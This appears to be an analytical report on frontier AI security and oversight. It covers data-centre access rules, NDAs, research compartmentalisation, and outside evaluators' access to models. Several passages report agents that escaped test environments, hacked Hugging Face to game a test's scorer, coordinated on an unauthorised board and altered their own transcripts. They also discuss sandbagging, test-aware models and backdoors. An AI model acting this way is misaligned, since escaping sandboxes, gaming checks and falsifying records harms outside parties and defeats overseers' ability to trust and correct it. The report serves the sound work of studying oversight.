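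The escort rule would also cover a fire inspector. She could enter, which a flat ban on visitors would prevent, but the company would have influence over when she arrives and what she sees. That seems reasonable for the racks, but much less so for diesel generators, chemical stores and cooling equipment, which an operator can usually keep outside the Red Zone and which an environmental inspector may need to see without warning. The SL5 draft builds on a general US catalogue of controls, under which organisations should also consider the risks of two-person rules when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response.

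Some proposals for encouraging better security could weaken outside inspection. In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) suggested that governments could reward companies for reaching high security levels with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. Cheaper electricity would cost the public money. Exemptions from building regulations could remove an outside check just as the building becomes harder for outsiders to inspect, and protecting model weights does not require a weaker fire code. She also mentioned other regulatory exemptions, so governments have alternatives.

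### Neighbours and non-disclosure agreements

People who live near a planned data centre mostly ask about electricity bills, water and noise, but their local officials have often signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) promising not to answer. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed one, according to AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*. The institute, which campaigns against such agreements, takes the count from a 2025 article by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby. WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals* reports NDAs in four of seven major projects in Wisconsin, including one for a Meta complex in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000 people.

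These NDAs can be very broad. In Oklahoma, The Frontier found some that forbid officials to reveal that they are talking to a developer. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a landowner who refused to sign an NDA in exchange for limited information about a project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the company's name. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that officials in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, negotiated with the developer Applied Digital under NDAs, and that the secrecy made residents distrust their leaders.

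The stated purpose of these agreements is mainly to protect the companies' business. Secrecy is legitimate while a developer is still buying land, because the price could well rise once people learn who is buying, and similar secrecy is common in other kinds of development. That reason no longer applies once the developer controls the site, and it never justified withholding the expected water use from people who share the supply. Outsiders can also sometimes work out the figures themselves. Sand Springs, Oklahoma, expects $100 million over 25 years from a 2 per cent fee on a data centre's electricity use, which implies electricity spending of about $200 million a year if the fee applies to the bill.

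Several governments have started to limit the use of NDAs in data-centre projects. Pima County, Arizona, now requires NDAs to expire and all details to become public 90 days before a vote, according to the AI Now Institute. This rule is compatible with the commercial argument for NDAs, since developers can still keep a project secret during early negotiations, and it gives residents three months to object. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor barred state agencies under his authority from using NDAs in data-centre projects. When the Sun-Gazette (2026) asked what this meant for municipal agreements, his press office did not answer directly. Banning NDAs would not be enough to end the secrecy. Officials also kept quiet in the three Wisconsin communities without an NDA, and in the suburb of DeForest they worked on a $12 billion proposal for months before announcing it.

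### The Texas audit

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main electricity grid, partly because some had failed to comply with an earlier survey of water and power use, as POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* reports. Companies had to disclose their expected power and water use, public subsidies, noise controls and who controlled them, or be refused a connection.

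The grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts, over five times Texas's record demand. Many of these projects will probably never be built. When ERCOT sorted the large requests in September, it excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study and put only 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier. These figures come from National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, which also describes the two pauses that accompanied the audit. A halt on environmental permits began on 21 September and ended in mid-November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted its separate pause on new grid connections.

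By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects had answered the state's questions. Those that didn't answer risked losing their power supply. ERCOT had promised to publish only combined results, but it then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to release their individual answers. Developers could refuse without penalty, and only six agreed, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

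ERCOT thought that asking for exact coordinates might have deterred developers, so it asked for the county instead. If location was the real worry, many more companies should agree to release their answers before ERCOT publishes them in January. If few do, the reasons are probably commercial or political, though ERCOT's all-or-nothing form makes the result harder to interpret, because a developer who objects to releasing one answer must withhold them all. A planned site's precise location can also be a commercial secret even if it wouldn't help an attacker. The state will not name the projects that refuse, so residents may be unable to tell whether a nearby project declined or was never asked.

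The audit's findings were due on 10 December, and the utility commissioners were to discuss them publicly a week later. According to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026), the governor's pause left out data centres that generate their own power and need no grid connection. The threat of withholding a connection therefore gives the audit no leverage over them.

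### Inspectors under an international agreement

No international agreement yet caps the computing power that a country may use to train AI. If one did, giving its inspectors access would be the hardest access problem, because some of them might work for a state that SL5 is meant to keep out. A host country would have good reason to refuse them the weights, the code and any unsupervised time near the racks, but much less reason to refuse a chip count or an electricity meter reading.

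Inspectors can estimate how many chips a site could be running by metering its power from outside the Red Zone. Suppose a country declares 20,000 chips at a site, and each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts. The site should then draw about 30 megawatts. If the meter shows 75, there is enough power for 50,000 chips, and the inspectors can ask what the other 45 megawatts are for. The meter cannot show what the chips are computing. For that, inspectors might use remote attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically which software it is running. Thiergart and colleagues want this feature for security, so it could serve both security and inspection if the inspectors trusted the manufacturer.

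Inspectors who went inside would need instruments, which the host would see as unscreened hardware. To address this, the inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the host choose one at random to take apart before they use another. American rules already allow some foreigners in secure buildings. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) include a chapter on spaces for "second party" staff, who come from the closest US allies. Inspectors from rival countries would need stricter terms, perhaps closer to the managed access used in nuclear inspections.

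A foreign government is also unlikely to accept a certificate signed by the company's own security officer. All of these checks depend on knowing that a site exists. A large undeclared data centre would be hard to hide from satellites, but a smaller one with its own generators would not show up in grid electricity records.

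## What does hardening cost the people who build and study the models?

Physical security keeps outsiders away from a company's machines, but it doesn't protect the know-how in researchers' heads. The main way to protect know-how is compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the part their work requires. A spy who recruits one employee then gets only that employee's part. Honest employees must also work within these limits every day, whether or not a spy ever targets the company.

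Weights need less of this because staff can use a model without handling the file, whereas an engineer can't use a training technique without knowing what it is. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), adds that the most valuable ideas are not always harder to steal. Its example is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer design behind today's language models. The idea is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call, which an egress limit would not prevent.

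The case for protecting such ideas is strong. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who stole a year's progress could match the developer with a little over a third of the computing power it would otherwise need. The rival would still need chips, data and good engineers, and might have found the same idea itself within weeks. Strict compartments therefore make most sense for a few ideas that others are unlikely to find soon. The study leaves each developer to decide which ideas those are.

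Dividing information into more compartments also creates more boundaries that people have to work across. Five compartments make ten pairs of teams that may need something from each other, and ten compartments make 45.

### RAND's study of know-how

The study extends RAND's earlier work on model weights. RAND gathered 20 experts for a workshop in May 2025, ten in San Francisco and ten contributing separately, and interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts rated how feasible each attack was and how well various defences would work. The resulting list has 44 attacks. RAND took 38 from the earlier study and added six that matter more for know-how, such as coaxing a researcher into talking, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning secrets from former employees.

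RAND then set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as the levels for weights. A developer can aim for different levels for insights and weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff start to notice the constraints at ISL3, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints at ISL4 and ISL5 to change how the whole organisation works.

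These statements about cost are judgements. The experts did not time any researchers or count the experiments that anyone gave up, and RAND did not compare the output of companies with strict and loose rules. The make-up of the panel matters here too. Four participants had expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human spying, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. I would be inclined to say the panel knew more about stopping spies than about slowing researchers, but

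 that is only an inference from their fields.

The experts largely agreed on the lower levels and on the need for compartments. Most of those with an intelligence background thought expensive physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray radio signals, were essential, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it. As in the study of weights, the experts also disagreed about measures that hurt productivity and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden, which is hard to settle because nobody has measured that burden.

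### One researcher at four levels

The study uses an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, to show how compartments work. Dr. Chen chooses training data, and another team has found a training recipe that saves much computing power. She needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data, because her team is about to decide which data to collect.

At ISL2, a company shares sensitive research only with people who need it. An employee who needs another team's research asks her manager, who asks the head of that team, who sends a summary without the recipe itself. The company relies more on people's good sense and manners than on software to enforce this limit.

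ISL3 makes the compartments formal, and each has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the owner of that compartment authorises the transfer. The transfer triggers a monitoring alert because nothing has passed between these two teams before. Dr. Chen can no longer use her own laptop for research, and security staff may spot-check her desk.

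At ISL4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her if it leaked. The operating system tags any document she bases on the summary and blocks its export. She can work remotely only from approved fixed locations, needs permission for foreign travel, and has to report relationships that someone could use to put pressure on her. She also can no longer use any AI coding assistant that runs on an outside company's servers.

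At ISL5, an employee who needs information about the recipe doesn't know who works on it. Her request goes through administrators who may not see its technical content. Two researchers prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her on a disk under a two-person rule. She can't work on protected know-how from home, her travel is restricted, and the company may require her to live on or near the site. She also can't belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Some insights may be limited to people cleared by a single country, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers at AI companies.

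Dr. Chen gets a summary rather than the full record at every level from ISL2 upwards, so the stricter levels mainly add delay and make it harder to ask follow-up questions. The difficulty of asking follow-up questions may well matter more than the delay, because a summary covers only what she thought to ask about. If the recipe fails on a kind of data that neither team thought to mention, she would probably have noticed by reading the full record. With only a summary, she may not find out until her team has bought the wrong data.

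### What safety researchers lose

Safety researchers have a harder version of Dr. Chen's problem. They are often looking for something that the team they are examining has missed or would prefer not to discuss, so a summary written by that team is a poor basis for their work.

If a model starts claiming to have run tests that it never ran, a researcher who can only send it questions can measure how often this happens. If she has the weights, she can also record the model's internal activity while it makes the false claim, look for a pattern that distinguishes it from honest reports, and retrain a copy to see whether the behaviour goes away. OpenAI's newer monitoring depends on this kind of work. Its first stage uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and nobody could build them from the model's answers alone.

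She also needs the training records to find the cause. Saved versions of the model from different stages of training would show when the false claims began, and the records might show that a new scoring rule had started rewarding confident reports at about that time. Without this evidence, she can report the fault but can only guess how to prevent it in the next model. At ISL4, working copies of sensitive data expire, for example when a project ends. This is a sensible protection against theft, but someone investigating a fault a year later will have to rely on what the company kept in its permanent store.

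Other teams' results matter because the same fault may turn up in several projects. Three teams might each dismiss a few odd cases, while someone who saw all the cases together would recognise a pattern. The ISL5 rule against belonging to two top compartments makes it hard to appoint such a person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the rule is particularly difficult for AI research, which often combines ideas from several fields.

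Another ISL4 measure could mislead researchers. To trace leaks, a company can plant "canary traps", slightly altered versions of training recipes or settings, and watch for them outside the company. A safety researcher who tried to reproduce a result from an altered recipe might get a different answer and not know why. The company could avoid this by changing only the wording and keeping the numbers the same.

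Safety staff can do all of this work inside the protected environment if someone builds the tools they need and gives them access across compartments.

### "Everything or nothing" at OpenAI

OpenAI is the best-known example of an AI company that compartmentalizes its work. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people close to the company, described a practice called tenting, under which only staff cleared for a project could learn about it. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* says that while the model o1 was in development, only employees cleared for it could discuss it in shared office spaces. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays reports that the rules made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, but added that staff were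 later getting access to what they needed without being let in on the rest.

Both articles repeat the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. The report contains no figures, but it suggests that some of the burden came from badly drawn compartments, since OpenAI could reduce it while keeping them. The measures also don't match one of the threats that prompted them. OpenAI sped up the changes after accusing DeepSeek of distillation, which requires only a model's answers, and limiting office conversation about o1 doesn't protect those answers.

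### Isolation and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded in August by tightening its research environment, mainly to keep models from escaping. Researchers have to work within these new barriers just as they do with barriers against spies.

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. A larger run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and some smaller experiments were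 still on hold on 1 September.

OpenAI says the work incurred "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, and a company under criticism for an accident has some reason to stress how much it is spending on safety. It does say that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, or about one extra processor for every five, though the share varies a lot between kinds of work. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), outside experts estimate that investigating the July incident used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That is a cost of the accident, not of the barriers, and if anything it is a reason to spend money on them.

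OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, and many other projects were still waiting when it announced this. A company can therefore tighten its security without making safety researchers wait longest.

The barriers have become stricter since then. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked and announced this on 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models now train with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI intends to keep the block until it considers its other safeguards adequate.

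Cutting training off from the internet is hard. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a few connections open to services for measurement, logging and identity checks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents the company set to attack these services found weaknesses in almost every one. A security engineer at OpenAI, quoted anonymously in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), said in September that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments, which need many different tools and resources.

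InfoCom also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who had warned that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would practically mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the benefit would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, though Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. His warning applies to disconnecting a whole data centre, whereas OpenAI has described a narrower block on the models' access during training, which should be much easier on staff. A company can also bring researchers' offices inside the protected network, as the draft SL5 standard allows, so that researchers don't have to move to the data centre.

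### The cost of waiting for approval

Requiring a second person's approval is a common control, and most companies could use their own records to measure how much time it takes. Suppose researchers make 400 requests a week and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each. Reviews then take about 67 hours a week, so two full-time reviewers working 40 hours each seem to be enough.

But requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins.

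| Full-time reviewers | Reviewers' paid hours a week | Average wait | Researchers' hours spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 23 minutes | 152 |
| 3 | 120 | 2 minutes | 15 |

With two reviewers, the researchers spend more than twice as long waiting as the reviewers spend reviewing. Adding a third reviewer saves the researchers about 137 hours for 40 hours' pay, even though that reviewer has little to do for much of the week.

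Many companies would instead ask colleagues to review requests between their own tasks. If the average wait then rises to four hours, and a researcher spends three of those hours on other work, she still loses an hour per request. Together the researchers lose 400 hours a week, or ten people's working time, although the accounts include only the 67 hours spent reviewing.

Approving routine requests automatically would help more than hurrying the reviewers. If 300 of the 400 requests are routine, reviewing the other 100 takes only 17 hours. Spending just a minute on each of the 400 would also save time, but a reviewer working that fast is unlikely to catch someone trying to steal a model.

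### How staff respond to burdensome controls

Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that staff may not follow security rules that make their work too hard. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that people weigh the effort a rule demands against its benefits, and that their willingness to make that effort runs out. In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse drew on 118 interviews at a multinational company. They found that when employees cared about security but couldn't do their jobs under the official rules, they made up their own rules.

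A researcher at an AI company who waits days for a shared folder might instead describe the result to a colleague over lunch, which leaves no log. The compartment would then have delayed the work without protecting the result. RAND's experts considered careless talk by employees a major risk, so this is a serious possibility. The workplace studies rely on interviews and mostly concern everyday rules such as password policies, so an AI company can't use them to estimate how many of its researchers would do this. But they are a reason to count workarounds before adding another control.

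### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual historical comparison. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, persuaded him to allow freer discussion among the laboratory's scientists, including a regular colloquium.

The physicist Richard Feynman described the drawback of the stricter approach in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Young technicians at the laboratory were running calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for, until Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. By Feynman's account, the group had solved three problems in the nine months before he told them and solved nine in the three months after, nine times the earlier rate. He was recalling these figures three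 decades later, and the group also changed how it organised the work, so knowing the purpose can't explain the whole increase.

Feynman also describes a safety problem at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee, where workers were handling uranium in solution without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. Secrecy had kept them from learning the physics they needed to avoid an accident. Oppenheimer told Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's workers were fully informed. The army gave way, and Feynman explained the physics.

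Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass still passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design. Fuchs worked on the physics of that design, so he would have known a great deal about it under almost any limits on discussion. He had also passed on secrets from his earlier work in New York. Better vetting might have done more to stop him, since he had been a member of the German Communist Party.

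Stricter compartments did not keep spies out of Oak Ridge either. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked there as a health physics officer, and checking radiation levels gave him access to much of the site. If an AI company lets safety researchers cross its compartments, that broad access will make the researchers attractive to spies too. The company would still do better to vet them carefully and log what they open than to keep them out, because they need access to find hazards, just as the workers at Oak Ridge needed someone who was allowed to know what was in the tanks.

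## What can outside evaluators establish when the model stays behind the perimeter?

Safety researchers on a developer's staff can ask for access to another team's work, but outside evaluators have to negotiate for any access, and the developer usually decides what they may examine and for how long. Readers of an evaluation need to know these terms, because finding no problems means much less after four days of chatting with the model than after two months with the training records.

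### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between how closely an evaluator can examine a model, what the company tells her about it, and how much time she gets.

With black-box access, an outside evaluator can only query the model, but she may get to read its written reasoning or use a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Grey-box access lets her see the probability the model assigned to each possible next token and retrain it on her own examples. With white-box access, she can read and change all of the model's internal activity and set her own goal for the retraining.

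An outside evaluator can receive as little as a yes-or-no statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. She can also receive complete test reports and transcripts, which would let her check the company's claims herself.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table gives examples of claims an evaluator could make at each level.

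| Level | What evaluators get | A claim they can support | A claim they can't support | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, with safeguards off if needed, and basic information | "The model can do this" | "The model can't do this" | Dangerous answers, and how the safeguards work |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, and a description of the company's test methods | "The model failed at this even after we retrained it" | "The model wasn't hiding its ability" | Details of the architecture, and ways around the safeguards |
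| AL3 | White-box access, full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | "The company's published results match its records" | "The model has no dangerous behaviour" | Training methods, safety datasets and perhaps some of the weights |

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. An evaluator with AL1 access who gets a model to write working malware has shown that it can. If she fails, the model may lack the ability, or she may have prompted it in the wrong way. With AL2 access, she can retrain the model on good examples, and if it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. AL3 access also lets her look for internal signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

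The levels are less informative about time. Charnock and colleagues say AL1 leaves evaluators too little time to design their own tests, yet they set the same minimum of 20 business days for both AL1 and AL2. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

### Black-box against white-box testing

Stephen Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny sample of the requests a model could receive, so their results depend on how well they choose. Testing with requests alone has also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (wordings that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). Casper also worked on the access levels, and Charnock and colleagues rely heavily on the 2024 paper.

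Suppose a saboteur has trained a model to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular five-token sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 300 billion trillion possible sequences. An evaluator who tried a billion every second would need ten million years to try them all. With white-box access, she can instead calculate which changes to a request would push the model towards insecure code, or disturb its internal activity and see whether the behaviour appears. Neither method is sure to find the backdoor, but both are much better than guessing.

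The evidence for white-box testing comes mostly from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model, so they could not say how much more it would find in a leading commercial one.

Developers reply that deeper access exposes their secrets, and sometimes they are right. For example, a model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next tokens from an internal list of 8,000 numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list, which is part of the architecture. With white-box access, an attacker might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

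These are good reasons not to send evaluators a copy of the model, but weaker reasons to refuse white-box access on the developer's own servers, where a software interface can permit certain measurements without releasing the model. The developer can also log what evaluators do, close their accounts automatically and have them work on site. Secure enclaves might eventually reduce the exposure further.

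Working on site also avoids a conflict with egress limits, because the evaluator needs to take out only a summary. If a model has 80 layers and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers, recording all of them takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A thousand answers of a thousand tokens each would produce 1.3 terabytes, which would take about 15 days to export at 1 megabyte a second.

### How many runs are enough?

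Evaluators need time partly because some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model misbehaves once in 5,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in a single run is 4,999 in 5,000. The chance of seeing none in a series of runs is that fraction raised to the power of the number of runs. The table is based on an assumed rate of 60 runs an hour, day and night.

| Runs | Time needed | Chance of missing the behaviour |
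|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 82% |
| 7,200 | 5 days | 24% |
| 15,000 | 10.4 days | 5% |
| 40,320 | 28 days (20 business days) | 0.03% |

An evaluator who sees nothing in 1,000 runs has learned very little about a behaviour that occurs about once in 5,000 runs. At that rate, a model given ten million tasks a day would misbehave about 2,000 times a day.

A developer could get the same improvement by allowing more runs an hour. At ten times the rate, 15,000 runs would take about a day. But someone still has to read the transcripts, which would take 250 hours at one minute each, and the evaluators also need time to design the test and repeat it if something goes wrong. Grey-box access can save time when the dangerous output is a short, known answer, because the evaluator can read its probability from the model instead of waiting for it to appear. This doesn't work for something like a long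 hacking attempt with many possible routes.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble the situations in which the model misbehaves. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, even a million clean runs may prove nothing about how it behaves elsewhere. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

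Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with that model in one passage and one week in another. Both figures are far below the 20 business days that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. The code is a voluntary set of rules that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI law.

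On access, the code is much vaguer. It requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, so on their reading a signatory must give evaluators at least AL1. They admit that others may read the code differently. A company that offered little more than chat access for a month could probably argue that this was "appropriate". The 20 days are easier to enforce because anyone can count them.

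Developers reasonably object to longer tests because a model may change during the 20 days, leaving evaluators testing a version that nobody will use. The obvious remedy is to test earlier and then check what has changed, but that requires access during development, which evaluators have rarely had.

### Six days at OpenAI

Tests of a finished model can't reveal what happened before it was finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, well before any release, so no test of the final version could have caught the problem. It adds that some risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every copy in use.

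The investigation of the July incident shows how much more outsiders can find with inside access. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to an unauthorised message board.

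They concluded from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had set out to cheat on a hacking test, and some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face could have seen the break-in in its own logs, but it would have had great difficulty working out this motive without the agents' reasoning.

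The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. If they had only had the original two days, they might well have published that mistake.

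Even so, the transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". The agents under investigation had also found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained such changes, all of them small. Investigators need logs that the agents can't alter. White-box access to the model wouldn't solve this problem, because the fault is in the records.

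OpenAI decided the scope, leaving out earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

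The findings are therefore good evidence about what the agents did but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for investigations that would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing basic facts first.

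### When the test itself is dangerous

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators need to give it something to attack, and they may switch off safeguards that would make it refuse. A mistake in the test environment can then harm people unconnected to the test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that, during cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. METR is also investigating these incidents.

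On 31 August 2026, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced a temporary halt to external cyber evaluations. A halt is easy to defend while no one knows how the models escaped. But it also stops outsiders from learning more about a model's hacking ability just after an accident has given them a reason to investigate it.

Evaluators' environments can be a security risk even if every evaluator is honest. A developer has good reason to check that an environment blocks outgoing connections, that its practice targets don't share addresses with real companies, and that someone can stop a run at any hour. These checks need not compromise the evaluators' independence as long as they concern containment. Requiring the developer's approval for the questions evaluators put to the model would go beyond a security check.

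### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a commitment to "employee-like access" covering training, evaluation and deployment. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

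Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give METR employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo, METR, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.

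The terms differ a great deal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports those at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's at length. (Mowshowitz is the blogger behind thezvi.)

| Evaluator | What it may examine | What it may publish |
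|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without needing approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo, at OpenAI | Selected models and saved training versions, with related data, records and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
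| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Results for released models only, with redactions |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to the September promise. Six METR staff have company computers and office space. Anthropic withholds the architecture from them, which is reasonable because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If it does dispute one, readers at least know that the two sides disagree.

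OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. One claim the team will assess is that models have not attempted this during internal use. As in the calculation above, the team can only say how often such attempts occurred in the records it saw, so the selection of records matters as much as the number of months.

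METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, where METR can set its own priorities. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models' internals, a kind of access that nobody seemed to have tried on closed models as of January. Their work is harder to describe as outside evaluation because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. It may still make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it.

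The limits on conversation may be the most damaging. Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. Its evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in the same report that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

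Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes. But suppose an engineer mentions that her team stopped checking one kind of alert in March. To publish that, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or persuade OpenAI to confirm it. If it could do neither, it could report OpenAI's refusal and how that limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

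Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

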